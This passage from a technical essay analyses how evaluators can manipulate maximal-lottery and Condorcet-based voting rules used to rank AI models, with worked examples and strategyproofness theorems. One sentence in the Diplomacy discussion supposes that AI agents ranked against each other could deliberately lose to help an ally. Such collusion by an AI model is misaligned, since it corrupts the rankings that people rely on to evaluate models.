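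A developer may also care whether its model comes fifth or ninth. One could apply the 1973 result to complete rankings by treating each ranking as an outcome, which gives six outcomes for three models. But the result would then allow evaluators to have any preferences over those six rankings, including wanting C first only when B is last. Real evaluators' preferences are probably more regular, and the theorem doesn't show whether lying would ever help evaluators with such preferences.

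Publishing a top tier raises a different difficulty if the hospital's purchasing department later picks one model from it on grounds that nobody can predict. An evaluator needs some idea of what the department will do to tell whether she prefers a tier of A, B and C to a tier of B alone. Gibbard's 1977 framework gives everyone the same probabilities for the final choice. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, object that this is implausible when something other than chance determines the choice. Their example is the US presidential election of 1824, which the House of Representatives decided. The result surprised some voters more than others.

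Duggan and Schwartz therefore use a stricter test for manipulation. The voter may assign any nonzero probabilities to the options in the honest set and in the set her lie would produce. Her lie counts as manipulation only if, for every such assignment, some utility scale that fits her ranking makes the new set better. Equivalently, either the new set contains an option she prefers to everything in the honest set, or the honest set contains an option she likes less than everything in the new set. An extreme optimist would lie in the first case and an extreme pessimist in the second.

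They proved that with three or more options, every rule is manipulable by this test if it meets three conditions:

- Every option belongs to the winning set for some ballots.
- No voter's first choice is always the only winner.
- There is a single winner when everyone submits the same ranking, and also when one voter departs from it only by swapping the top two options.

The top tier of a maximal lottery meets these conditions whenever there are at least three evaluators. In the near-unanimous cases, one model beats every other by a majority, so the tier contains only that model. Publishing a tier instead of probabilities therefore doesn't make the rule immune to manipulation.

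This conclusion depends on the test, however. Duggan and Schwartz consider an even stricter one, in which a single utility scale must make the new set better whatever probabilities the voter has in mind. With three voters and three options, one rule that passes this test picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and all three options otherwise. For a panel of that size, these are exactly the options that the maximal lottery might choose, since it gives each model one chance in three when the three evaluators' rankings form a cycle.

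Suppose an evaluator values A, B and C at 3, 2 and 0, and can lie to replace a tier of all three with a tier of B alone. She has reason to lie if she expects the purchasing department to pick C from the three, but has reason to be honest if she expects it to pick A. Her lie would rely on a guess about how the department chooses, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to call that manipulation.

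### Evaluators with and without a stake

All of these theorems assume that evaluators care which model wins. An annotator who compares answers for an hourly wage may not. If she has no preference among the models, she values every lottery over them equally, so she has no reason to manipulate the rule, even though it remains manipulable. She may still answer carelessly to finish sooner, which would damage the results in a way Gibbard's theorem doesn't cover.

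Suppose an evaluator who works for C's developer thinks A writes the best letters but ranks C first because she wants her employer to win the contract. In voting theory she hasn't misreported, because a ballot is supposed to express what the voter wants to happen, though most people at the hospital would say she had. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" as a technical term for strategically misreporting one's preferences. By that definition, she would be manipulating only if, say, she would rather lose to A than to B but ranked A last because it is the stronger rival.

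A strategyproof rule therefore does not protect against ordinary bias, since a random dictatorship would deploy C every time it drew her ballot. To deal with bias, the hospital has to choose its evaluators carefully or stop them from recognising the models, as the organisers of the CLEVER test tried to do.

### Benchmark tasks as voters

When Lanctot and colleagues treat benchmark tasks as voters, nobody can vote strategically, since an Atari game has no preference about which agent wins. They don't include strategyproofness among the properties on which they compare voting rules. This is reasonable for a fixed set of tasks, and Gibbard's theorem gives no reason to avoid maximal lotteries in such cases.

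The people who choose the tasks may still have an interest in the result. Earlier researchers argued that adding copies of a task shouldn't change an evaluation. Lanctot and colleagues reject this requirement because it would leave no way to give important tasks more weight. Under their approach, a developer who could add several near-copies of a task that suits its model would in effect add votes. Gibbard's theorem doesn't cover this kind of influence because it applies to a fixed set of voters.

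The candidates themselves can also influence the votes. Lanctot and colleagues applied the same approach to 31,049 games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate and betray one another. Each game counts as a vote that ranks the players by how well they did. A player who deliberately loses to help an ally changes that vote, even though the game's result is recorded correctly. AI agents that are ranked by playing against each other could do something similar.

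### Questions of fact

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish tasks such as mathematics and coding, which often have objective criteria for success, from tasks such as writing and practical guidance, which often have no single right answer. Some questions for a hospital panel have a right answer that nobody yet knows, such as which of two models gives correct drug doses more often. An evaluator's report on that question is evidence, whereas a report on which letter reads better expresses a taste. If all the evaluators want the more accurate model, their interests don't conflict, and Gibbard's picture of voters with competing preferences doesn't fit them.

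Even so, an evaluator may do better by voting against her own findings. Suppose earlier studies make it 90% likely that A is more accurate than B. Three evaluators then run independent tests, each of which has a 60% chance of identifying the more accurate model, and the hospital deploys whichever model gets more votes. One evaluator's test favours B. Her vote matters only when the other two disagree. If they vote according to their results, those results cancel out, and the earlier studies and her own test together make it about 86% likely that A is more accurate. She should therefore vote for A, which is also what the hospital would want.

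With only two candidates, majority voting is strategyproof in Gibbard's sense. The trouble comes from counting votes while ignoring the earlier studies. The hospital can avoid it by asking for test results instead of votes and weighing them together with everything else it knows. It can also repeat a test if it suspects that someone has a stake in the answer, which it couldn't do if the question were a matter of taste.

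### Choices between two models

When only two models can win, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie, and a maximal lottery picks the same winner except when there is a tie. This covers the common decision of whether to replace a model already in use with a newer one.

However, the two candidates must be fixed before the panel votes. If the same evaluators first cut a list of ten models to two finalists, any of the ten may be able to win, and Gibbard's theorems apply to the procedure as a whole. An evaluator could help a weak rival into the final so that her favourite faces an easier opponent.

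### Panels with a Condorcet winner

Gibbard's theorem applies to rules that work for every possible combination of rankings. But if we consider only the combinations with a Condorcet winner, deploying that winner is strategyproof.

Let w be the Condorcet winner when everyone is honest, and suppose one evaluator prefers another model, x, to w. Her honest ballot already counts for x in the comparison with w, and w still wins. She can't give x any more votes against w by lying, so x can't become the Condorcet winner. She can only help a model against w if she likes it less than w.

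The rule also resists manipulation by groups. If several evaluators replace w with x by lying together, at least one of them must have preferred w to x and reported the opposite. She ends up worse off, so she had no reason to join. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023) make this argument in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, where they also work out which other rules are strategyproof.

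Their theorem covers panels with an odd number of voters, at least three options and a Condorcet winner, and rules under which each option can win for certain. Such a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is a probability mixture of a random dictatorship and the Condorcet rule, which always picks the Condorcet winner. The hospital could, for example, toss a coin to decide whether to draw one ballot or deploy the Condorcet winner. If it wants no element of random dictatorship, the only such strategyproof rule is the Condorcet rule. Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly had earlier proved a similar result for rules without chance.

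Maximal lotteries choose the Condorcet winner whenever the reports contain one, so on such panels they have the guarantee against manipulation that Gibbard's theorem rules out in general.

Brandt and colleagues proved that the guarantee disappears on any larger connected collection of rankings, where only random dictatorships are strategyproof. Connected means roughly that one can get from any combination to any other by swapping neighbouring models on one ballot at a time without leaving the collection. Adding one combination can be enough to lose the guarantee. With nine evaluators, the added combination could have four who rank the models A, B, C, three who rank them C, B, A, one who ranks them B, C, A and one who ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by five votes to four.

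This is because strategyproofness tightly limits the probabilities a rule can assign in such a cycle. Suppose the rule is a mixture of a random dictatorship and the Condorcet rule wherever there is a Condorcet winner. In the cycle, five evaluators prefer A to B. If all five move A to the top of their ballots, no model moves past B, so under a strategyproof rule B's probability can't change. But A is now the Condorcet winner, so B's probability comes only from the random dictatorship. The same must have been true in the cycle. Similar arguments apply to A and C, so in the cycle all three models' probabilities come only from the random dictatorship. Since these probabilities add up to one, the Condorcet rule's weight must be zero.

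This argument works only if there is a cycle that a single evaluator can create or undo. Brandt and colleagues note that if a combination of rankings differs on at least two ballots from every combination with a Condorcet winner, a rule can produce any result there without giving an evaluator acting alone a reason to lie.

With an even number of evaluators, a Condorcet winner leads every rival by at least two votes. One false ballot can reduce that lead to a tie but can't make another model win. Brandt and colleagues obtain parallel results for even panels by adding a fixed ranking that breaks majority ties.

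The guarantee requires a Condorcet winner in the evaluators' reports as well as in their true preferences. Brandt and colleagues cite strong evidence that real elections usually have a Condorcet winner, and Lanctot and colleagues found one both in the Atari data and on AgentBench, although their voters were tasks. But an evaluator on the hospital's panel who dislikes the Condorcet winner may be able to submit a false ballot that creates a cycle in the reports. The Condorcet rule then selects no winner, and the hospital needs a rule that also handles cycles, such as a maximal lottery. The evaluator gains if she prefers the resulting lottery to the system that would have won with honest ballots.

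The hospital could prevent this if the models lay along a line, say from most cautious to most permissive, and every evaluator liked a model less the further it was from her favourite in either direction. An odd-sized panel with such preferences, called single-peaked, always has a Condorcet winner, so the hospital could rule out cycles by accepting only ballots that fit the line. With three models, a ballot fits if it doesn't rank the middle model last. But four of the hospital's nine evaluators rank C last, three rank B last and two rank A last, so the hospital would have to reject some honest ballots whichever model it put in the middle.

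## Worked examples of false comparisons under maximal lotteries

A short calculation shows whether either of the hospital's two B supporters can gain by lying under the maximal lottery. When majorities among three models form a cycle, a simple formula gives the lottery and shows which false comparisons would benefit an evaluator.

### The lottery for a three-model cycle

Suppose A beats B by a margin of r, B beats C by s, and C beats A by t. Write p(A), p(B) and p(C) for the probabilities in the maximal lottery. In the game that defines it, the lottery must at least break even against an opponent who always names the same model:

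- against A, t × p(C) ≥ r × p(B)
- against B, r × p(A) ≥ s × p(C)
- against C, s × p(B) ≥ t × p(A)

The second line makes p(A) at least s/r times p(C), the first makes p(C) at least r/t times p(B), and the third makes p(B) at least t/s times p(A). Putting these together, p(A) is at least p(A), because the fractions cancel. If any of the inequalities were strict, p(A) would have to be greater than itself, so all three must be equalities. Since the probabilities add up to one,

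p(A) = s/(r + s + t), p(B) = t/(r + s + t), p(C) = r/(r + s + t).

So each model's probability is the margin between the other two, divided by the sum of the three margins. At the hospital the margins are 5, 3 and 1, so A's probability is 3/9, B's is 1/9 and C's is 5/9, as before.

*An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 2018) gives an example with 100 voters, of whom 49 rank the options C, A, B, 48 rank them A, B, C, and three rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 94 votes, C beats A by 4 and B beats C by 2, so the lottery gives C a probability of 0.94, B 0.04 and A 0.02. B is twice as likely to win as A, although 97 of the 100 voters prefer A to B. It may also seem odd that C's probability depends on the size of A's majority over B. The paper presents the example in the lottery's favour, because a variant that ignores the size of each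 majority would give B a one-in-three chance.

For a manipulator, the formula means that she can change a model's chances by misreporting a comparison that doesn't involve it.

### Voting against a favourite

In a new panel of nine evaluators, three rank the models A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. Every majority is six to three, so all the margins are 3 and each model has a one-in-three chance of being chosen.

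Now one of the evaluators who prefers A, then B, then C reports B, A, C instead. A's margin over B drops from 3 to 1 and the other two margins stay at 3. C's probability is the margin between A and B divided by the total, so it falls to 1/7, and A and B rise to 3/7 each. The same lie has a very different effect if the hospital draws one ballot at random and deploys its first choice:

| | A | B | C |
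|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, honest ballot | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Maximal lottery, false ballot | 3/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 |
| Random dictatorship, false ballot | 2/9 | 4/9 | 3/9 |

Under the maximal lottery, the lie raises her chance of getting A from 33% to 43%, and her chance of getting A or B from 67% to 86%. She therefore gains under any utilities consistent with her ranking. If she values A at 1, C at 0 and B somewhere in between, her expected utility rises by 0.10 to 0.19, depending on how much she likes B. Under random dictatorship, the lie always hurts her because it gives B one of A's chances of being drawn.

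The evaluator helped A by voting against it. In the game that defines the lottery, a larger margin for A over B makes A more attractive to an opponent, and the best reply to A is C. A larger margin therefore raises C's probability. By reducing that margin, the evaluator lowers the probability of C, which she likes least.

The example also shows that maximal lotteries are not monotonic. A rule is monotonic if moving a model up someone's ballot, and changing nothing else, never lowers its chance of winning. If the evaluator switches from B, A, C back to her honest ranking, she moves A up, but A's probability of winning falls from 3/7 to 1/3. Rivest and Shen (2010) recommend maximal lotteries for real elections in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, but they acknowledge this flaw and trace it to the same three-way cycle.

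Nash learning from human feedback, a method for training language models, has the same flaw. It looks for something close to a maximal lottery over a model's possible answers, with a penalty for departing from the model's starting probabilities. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, applied the corresponding voting rule to people's real rankings of four answers to a prompt. When they moved one answer up one person's ranking, that answer's probability fell from 0.59 to 0.45. They proved that a heavy enough penalty prevents such reversals. For full rankings without ties, the penalty's weight must be at least 0.125, but the method's inventors reported results with a weight of 0.008.

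Holliday and colleagues don't think this is a reason to reject the method, but they question whether the properties that single out maximal lotteries are more compelling than monotonicity, which they regard as arguably part of what it means to align a model with people's preferences. An evaluation panel may also have trouble detecting this kind of false ballot. A hospital that suspects an evaluator of favouring A would probably look for ballots that rank A suspiciously high, but this evaluator's false ballot ranks A lower than she really does.

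### The hospital's panel

Suppose one of the hospital's two evaluators who prefer B, then C, then A reports C, B, A instead. B's margin over C falls from 3 to 1. The probability of A, her last choice, falls from 33% to 14% (1/7), while B's rises from 11% to 14% (1/7) and C's from 56% to 71% (5/7). So she gains by lying, again whatever her utilities are.

She could also report C, A, B, which puts her favourite last. A's margin over B then rises to 7 and B's margin over C falls to 1, so A gets 1/9, B gets 1/9 and C gets 7/9. This is also better for her than reporting honestly, because probability moves from A to C while B keeps its 1/9. Brandt and colleagues give a five-voter example of this lie, in which the voter's second choice rises from 1/5 to 3/5, her last choice falls from 3/5 to 1/5, and her favourite stays at 1/5. In the hospital example, swapping her top two is the better lie if C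 is worth less to her than halfway between A and B, and putting B last is better if C is worth more.

The other seven evaluators may also gain by reporting false comparisons. Each of the four who prefer A, then B, then C can swap her top two, which changes the lottery to 3/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 3/7 for C. She prefers this lottery whatever her utilities are. Three evaluators rank C first, A second and B last. Because C beats A by a single vote, any one of them can make A win with certainty by swapping her top two, but she gains only if her utility for A is more than five-sixths of the way from her utility for B to her utility for C.

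All nine evaluators at the hospital rank the systems in the order of the cycle, from different starting points. An evaluator whose ranking ran against the cycle, such as A, C, B, could also gain. If she falsely reported that she prefers B to C, B's margin over C would grow by 2, which would raise A's probability and lower those of B and C.

When an odd-sized panel's honest rankings of three models produce a majority cycle, nearly every evaluator can tell a lie that helps her whatever her utilities are. The exceptions are evaluators whose rankings follow the cycle and whose first choice beats their second by one vote.

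### Larger panels

The gains so far are large partly because nine is a small number. Suppose n evaluators divide into the same equal thirds, so that every margin is n/3. If one evaluator who prefers A, then B, then C swaps her top two, A's margin over B becomes n/3 − 2 and the three margins add up to n − 2. A's probability is then (n/3)/(n − 2), which exceeds one third by

2/(3(n − 2)).

| Evaluators | Increase in A's probability |
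|---|---|
| 9 | 0.095 |
| 99 | 0.0069 |
| 999 | 0.00067 |
| 9,000 | 0.00007 |

With 9,000 evaluators, the lie changes the result in A's favour about once in 13,500 draws. Few people would go to much trouble for so small a gain, and even a slight dislike of lying would probably outweigh it.

A coordinated group can still gain a lot. If 1,000 of the 3,000 evaluators with this ranking all swap A and B, A's margin over B falls from 3,000 to 1,000, and A and B again get 3/7 each. The group makes up a ninth of the panel, as the single liar did in the panel of nine. But if more than 1,500 of them swap, B beats both A and C, and the hospital is certain to deploy B, their second choice.

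A lone liar benefits less as the panel grows in this example because the margins grow too. Margins don't always grow with the panel, and a large panel that is almost evenly split can be as sensitive as a small one. The formula explains the jump that Khalaf and colleagues found with their English and Spanish speakers. Just past the even split, model 3 beats model 1 by almost nothing, so model 2 gets almost no probability. The other two margins are equal, so models 1 and 3 share the rest evenly.

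### Unseating a Condorcet winner

When the honest reports contain a Condorcet winner, nobody can lie to replace it with another Condorcet winner she likes better. But she may be able to create a cycle. Suppose five evaluators compare models W, X and Y:

| Evaluators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | X, W, Y |
| 2 | W, X, Y |
| 1 | Y, W, X |
| 1 | X, Y, W |

W beats both X and Y by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery picks W with certainty. X beats Y by four votes to one.

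The evaluator in the first row wants X and can report X, Y, W, moving W from second place to last. Y then beats W by three votes to two, which creates a cycle in which W beats X by 1, X beats Y by 3, and Y beats W by 1. By the formula, W gets 3/5 and X and Y get 1/5 each.

She has traded the certainty of W for a three-in-five chance of W, a one-in-five chance of X, which she prefers to W, and a one-in-five chance of Y, which she likes less. Her expected utility rises from 1 to 2.6 if she values X, W and Y at 10, 1 and 0, but falls from 9 to 7.4 if she values them at 10, 9 and 0. She gains only if she prefers X to W more strongly than she prefers W to Y.

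In an odd-sized panel, this lie always gives the evaluator's least favourite model, Y, at least as much probability as her favourite, X. She can reverse W's lead over Y only if that lead is a single vote, and Y then leads W by a single vote. X's probability is therefore 1 divided by the sum of the three leads, while Y's is W's lead over X divided by the same sum, and W's lead over X is at least 1. If W led X by 5, she would gain only if she preferred X to W more than five times as strongly as she preferred W to Y. The lie is thus a gamble for someone who strongly prefers X, whereas the lies in the earlier cycles helped whatever the evaluator's utilities were.

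The manipulation requires model Y to be a candidate, even though Y has no chance of winning when everyone is honest. If W and X were the only candidates, W would win by three votes to two and the evaluator could do nothing to prevent it. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) has an example in which adding an option gives a losing one a chance, even though nobody lies. Two of three voters prefer the first option to the second, so the second has no chance. Adding a third option that beats the first and loses to the second raises the second option's probability from zero to one third.

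A bigger panel does not protect against this sort of lie if the margins stay the same. Two evaluators with exactly opposite rankings cancel out in every comparison. If the hospital adds 4,498 such pairs to the panel of five, it has 9,001 evaluators with the original margins, and the first evaluator's false ballot still takes 40% of the probability away from W. In the evenly divided panel of 9,000, a single lie raised A's probability by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

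### How large a lead is safe

Each ballot adds 1 to a margin or subtracts 1 from it, so an evaluator who reverses a comparison changes the margin by 2, and k evaluators can change it by at most 2k. A Condorcet winner whose smallest margin is greater than 2k still beats every other model if any k evaluators lie. This holds for any number of candidate models, and the hospital can check the margins without knowing anyone's utilities.

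If a model beats every rival by at least seven votes to two in a panel of nine, its smallest margin is at least 5. Any two evaluators can lie without changing the winner, but three might be able to change it. If 1,000 people compare a model with its closest rival and 550 prefer it, its margin is 100, and it is safe unless at least 50 people reverse their votes. Each extra vote moves the margin by only 1, so someone adding votes would need at least 100 to produce a tie.

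The bound is conservative because it counts every evaluator as a potential liar. An evaluator has a motive to help unseat W only if she prefers some other model to it. Her lie can hurt W only if she ranks W above the model the lie would help, because otherwise her honest ballot already favors that model over W. With three models, only evaluators who rank W second meet both conditions.

That is why one of the earlier panels is safer than you would expect from its margins. Five evaluators ranked the models A, B, C and four ranked them B, C, A, so A beat each rival by one vote. By the bound, a single liar might be enough to unseat A. But the four evaluators with a reason to unseat A already rank it last, so they cannot lower its margins by lying.

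The bound also does not cover panels whose honest reports already form a cycle. In such a panel, a false ballot can shift the probabilities without reversing any majority, as it did in the panel of nine.

### What a manipulator has to know

In these examples, the evaluator knew how everyone else would report, but she didn't need to know that much, since the lottery depends only on the margins. To be sure that falsely reporting B, A, C helps her, the evaluator who prefers A, then B, then C needs to know three things about the other eight evaluators: that they put A ahead of B by at least two votes, that they don't put C ahead of B, and that they put C ahead of A by at least two votes. She doesn't need to know the exact margins or any individual's ranking.

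If she is wrong about any of this, she may pay for it:

| How the other eight compare the models | Lottery if she is honest (A, B, C) | Lottery if she reports B, A, C |
|---|---|---|
| A leads B by 2, B leads C by 2, C leads A by 4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3/7, 3/7, 1/7 |
| A and B tie, B leads C by 2, C leads A by 4 | 3/7, 3/7, 1/7 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B tie, B leads C by 2, A and C tie | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
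| B leads A by 4, C leads B by 4, A and C tie | 3/7, 1/7, 3/7 | 3/9, 1/9, 5/9 |

The first row is the original example. In the second, she gains only if B's value to her is more than three-quarters of the way from C's to A's. In the third, she gives up a certain win for her favourite. In the last row, the cycle runs in the opposite direction, so her false vote for B over A widens a margin she would want to narrow, which raises C's chance of winning.

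An evaluator needs more precise information to unseat a Condorcet winner, because the lie has no effect if W leads Y by three votes instead of one. She also has to know which of the other two models is stronger. On the panel of five, the evaluator who ranks the models Y, W, X might try the same lie by moving W to last place. X would then beat W by three votes to two. X already beats Y, so the hospital would be certain to deploy X, the model she likes least.

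Knowing everybody's opinions may not be enough, because other people can lie too. Each of the hospital's two B supporters gains by ranking C above B if the other is honest. If both do it, C beats B by five votes to four and wins outright. That leaves them worse off than if both had been honest, unless C's value to them is at least a quarter of the way from A's to B's. An evaluator therefore has to predict ballots rather than opinions, and the hardest ballots to predict may be those of people who share her ranking and see the same opportunity.

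How much an evaluator can find out depends on the procedure. If the hospital displays running totals for each pair while reports are still coming in, a late evaluator can read off the margins. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) proposes a procedure that requires much less from each voter. An urn holds many balls, each labelled with one option. In every round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls and picks the option she prefers. That option wins the round, and she relabels the other ball to match. Occasionally a random ball gets a random label, so that no option disappears for good. With enough balls and few random relabellings, the share of rounds that each option wins settles close to its probability in a maximal lottery.

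A voter who cares only about the current round has no reason to lie, because she is choosing between two options. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that a voter who also cares about later rounds may be able to skew the urn by choosing strategically. She would need a good idea of what is in the urn and how later voters will choose to do that reliably.

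## How manipulable maximal lotteries are under weaker definitions of gain

Under a maximal lottery, some lies help an evaluator whatever her utilities are, while others help only if she has certain utilities. Gibbard's 1977 definition counts both as manipulation. Later researchers asked whether maximal lotteries do better under definitions that count fewer lies as manipulation.

Any weaker definition of gain has to specify when an evaluator prefers one lottery to another, because her ranking of the models doesn't determine this. Aziz, Brandl and Brandt (2014) give an example in *On the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*. An evaluator who ranks the models A, B, C can choose either B for certain or a lottery with a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of C. If she goes by expected utility, she takes the lottery only when B's utility is less than two-thirds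 of the way from C's to A's.

### Four definitions of a gain

Suppose this evaluator gets an even chance of B or C by reporting honestly. The table shows four lotteries she might get by lying, and whether each counts as a gain under four definitions.

| Lottery after the lie | Some utilities | Pairwise comparison | All utilities | Sure thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 A, 1/2 B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
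| 1/2 A, 1/2 C | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2/5 A, 3/5 C | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1/4 A, 3/4 C | yes | no | no | no |

The first column shows the result of Gibbard's test, which a lie passes if it raises the evaluator's expected utility under at least one utility function consistent with her ranking. In the last row, the lie helps her if her utility for B is below the midpoint between her utilities for C and A.

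Under pairwise comparison, or PC, she imagines drawing one model from each lottery and prefers the lottery that more often gives the better model. In symbols, she prefers p to q if

Σ p(x)q(y) > Σ q(x)p(y),

where both sums run over all pairs in which she ranks x above y. In the third row, the new lottery gives the better model 40% of the time. It gives the worse one 30% of the time, when it picks C and the honest lottery would have picked B. In the last row, these figures are 25% and 37.5%, so she prefers to be honest. Brandt and colleagues interpret PC as a way of minimising the chance of regret.

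The "all utilities" column uses stochastic dominance as the test for a gain. The second lie passes this test because it turns her chance of B into a chance of A and leaves her chance of C unchanged. The third lie fails because it raises her chance of C, which would hurt her if she valued B nearly as much as A.

The sure-thing definition comes from *On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Aziz, Brandt and Brill, 2013). A lie counts as a gain only if it meets two conditions. Any shared model, meaning one that both the old and new lotteries can pick, must have the same probability in each. The evaluator must also prefer every model that only the new lottery can pick to every shared model, and every shared model to every model that only the old lottery can pick. The first lie meets both conditions because it replaces C with A and leaves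 B's probability unchanged, and she prefers A to B and B to C. The second lie fails because the shared model is C, and she doesn't prefer C to B, which only the old lottery can pick.

A lie that counts as a gain in one column also counts as a gain in every column to its left. A rule that prevents all the gains in the first column therefore can't be manipulated under any of the definitions.

Stochastic dominance can't rank every pair of lotteries, so there are two versions of strategyproofness. Weak strategyproofness forbids only lies that give the evaluator a lottery that dominates the one she would get by being honest. Gibbard's version, often called strong strategyproofness, also forbids lies that give her a lottery she can't rank against the honest one, because she might gain from it. According to *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024), a lie counts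 as manipulation under the strong version if it helps for at least one utility function, and under the weak version only if it helps for all of them. The two versions coincide under PC because it ranks every pair of lotteries.

PC, though, can give an evaluator preferences that no set of utilities can produce. An evaluator who ranks four models in the order A, B, C, D prefers B for certain to an even chance of B or C. But she is indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or D, and also between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C.

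### Lies that help whatever the utilities are

Each of the hospital's two B supporters can gain by lying, whatever their utilities are, so maximal lotteries aren't even weakly strategyproof. The size of the margins might be the cause, since those lies changed the size of a majority without reversing it. A variant of the maximal lottery uses only the sign of each margin, so a majority of one counts as much as a majority of nine.

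Brandl and colleagues show that this doesn't rule out manipulation once there are four models. In their example, three evaluators rank the models A, D, C, B; C, B, A, D; and B, D, A, C. Both versions of the lottery give A, B and C one chance in three each. If the third evaluator swaps her last two models and reports B, D, C, A, both versions give B, C and D one chance in three each, so her second choice, D, replaces her third choice, A. Whether the rule takes account of the size of majorities makes no difference here, because every majority is two to one.

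They also show that the margin-based lottery is manipulable whenever every possible ranking appears in the panel and every model loses to some other model. This can apply to a large panel comparing three models, because there are only six possible rankings. With five models there are 120, so a panel of nine could not include them all, though it may still be manipulable.

Other rules based on margins have the same problem. Brandt and Lederer proved that with five or more models, no rule that uses only the margins and treats all models alike can be both weakly strategyproof and ex post efficient. Their proof ends with an evaluator who, like the third evaluator, lies to replace one of three equally likely models with a better one.

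Rules that use more information than the margins can combine weak strategyproofness with either ex post efficiency or Condorcet-consistency. Brandt and Lederer conjecture that no rule has all three properties. However, for any ε > 0, some weakly strategyproof, Condorcet-consistent rule gives unanimously rejected models a total chance of at most ε.

### What the sure-thing result rules out

Aziz, Brandt and Brill proved that strict maximal lotteries are strategyproof under the sure-thing definition, even against groups of evaluators. A strict maximal lottery is a maximal lottery that gives positive probability to as many models as possible. The word "strict" matters only when there is more than one maximal lottery.

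The proof is simplest when the two lotteries have no model in common. Suppose an evaluator's lie moves the result from a lottery p to a lottery q, and she prefers every model in q to every model in p. On the honest reports, q loses to p in expected margin, because any model outside a strict maximal lottery loses to it. Her honest ballot already ranked every model in q above every model in p, so her lie can't improve q's result against p. Therefore q still loses to p on the false reports and can't be the result, because a maximal lottery can't lose to any other lottery. The full proof adds an argument for the models that the lotteries share.

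Aziz and colleagues call this kind of strategyproofness "rather weak". It rules out blatant manipulation, such as a lie that replaces one certain winner with another that the liar prefers. It doesn't rule out the lie that replaced A with D, because the evaluator who told it ranks the shared model B above D. It also doesn't rule out the lie by the hospital's B supporter that cuts A's chance from 33% to 14%. All three models remain possible after her lie, and the sure-thing definition never counts a change in probabilities among the same models as a gain.

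### When one of the outcomes is certain

PC counts more lies as gains than stochastic dominance does, so maximal lotteries fail PC-strategyproofness as well. But Brandt and colleagues report that maximal lotteries satisfy a restricted version called weak PC1-strategyproofness. PC1 compares two lotteries as PC does, but only if at least one of them gives some model a probability of one. Under a maximal lottery, no evaluator can gain in this sense by lying when one model is certain to be chosen, or by lying to make one certain. When there are several maximal lotteries, the result requires that the rule never pick one that makes a model certain to be chosen.

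To see why, suppose that an odd-sized panel has a Condorcet winner, W, and that one evaluator's lie changes the result to another lottery. As before, she can help only models she likes less than W to do better against it. Some of these may now lead W, but only by one vote, while W still leads each model she prefers by at least one. The new lottery must at least break even against W, so its chance of giving her something worse than W must be at least as large as its chance of giving her something better. By PC, then, she hasn't gained. The same reasoning in reverse covers lies that turn a lottery into a certain outcome.

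Brandl and colleagues proved the part about Condorcet winners for every version of the maximal lottery. This result doesn't contradict the earlier example, in which an evaluator gained by unseating W. That gain depended on how strongly the evaluator preferred X, and PC doesn't take the strength of preferences into account.

Maximal lotteries also satisfy PC-participation, which means that no evaluator does better by PC if she abstains. Let p be the lottery when she takes part and q the lottery when she doesn't. The expected margin of q over p is at least zero without her ballot, and that of p over q is at least zero with it. So her ballot can't have moved the expected margin in q's favour, which means that she doesn't prefer q. This is an advantage over Condorcet-consistent rules without chance, which Hervé Moulin showed can reward a voter for abstaining. Taking part may not make her strictly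 better off, however, since one more ballot often leaves the Condorcet winner in place.

### Hoang's result for blocs of voters

The PC guarantee for panels with a Condorcet winner covers one liar at a time. In *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System*, Hoang (2017) proved a stronger version for the variant that uses only the signs of the margins. If the honest reports contain a Condorcet winner, no bloc of voters who share a ranking, however large, can gain by PC. Hoang credits Rémi Peyre with the idea of the proof. Voters in the bloc can reverse only majorities they agreed with, so any model that now beats the Condorcet winner is one they like less than that winner. The new lottery must choose these models at least as often as the models that still lose to the Condorcet winner.

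The signs matter here, as one of Hoang's examples makes clear. Of 15 evaluators, seven rank the models A, B, C, three rank them B, A, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. B beats A by eight votes to seven and C by thirteen to two. If the seven A supporters all report A, C, B, then C beats B by nine votes to six, which creates a cycle. The result depends on the rule:

| Rule | A | B | C |
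|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, honest ballots | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Schulze method, false ballots | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin-based maximal lottery, false ballots | 3/9 | 5/9 | 1/9 |
| Sign-based maximal lottery, false ballots | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The Schulze method, which is deterministic, ignores the narrowest majorities until a winner emerges, so the bloc gets its favourite. Under the margin-based lottery, the bloc also gains by PC because it is three times as likely to get something better than B as something worse. Under the sign-based lottery, the two chances are equal. A hospital that fears coordinated voting by people with the same favourite therefore has a reason to ignore the size of majorities.

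It is harder to stop voters with different rankings from manipulating the result together. Hoang proved, using seven voters and four options, that every rule that always picks the Condorcet winner sometimes lets a group gain by PC. The sign-based lottery prevents this if the options lie along a line and everyone's preferences are single-peaked. The hospital wouldn't have to reject ballots that don't fit the line or know where each model belongs on it.

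Hoang recommends the sign-based version for practical use, but it can pick a lottery that every evaluator would want to exchange for the same other lottery, whatever their utilities. Brandl and colleagues proved that only the margin-based version always avoids such lotteries. The problem seems to be very rare, as they found no case of it in their simulations.

### Why Condorcet consistency conflicts with PC

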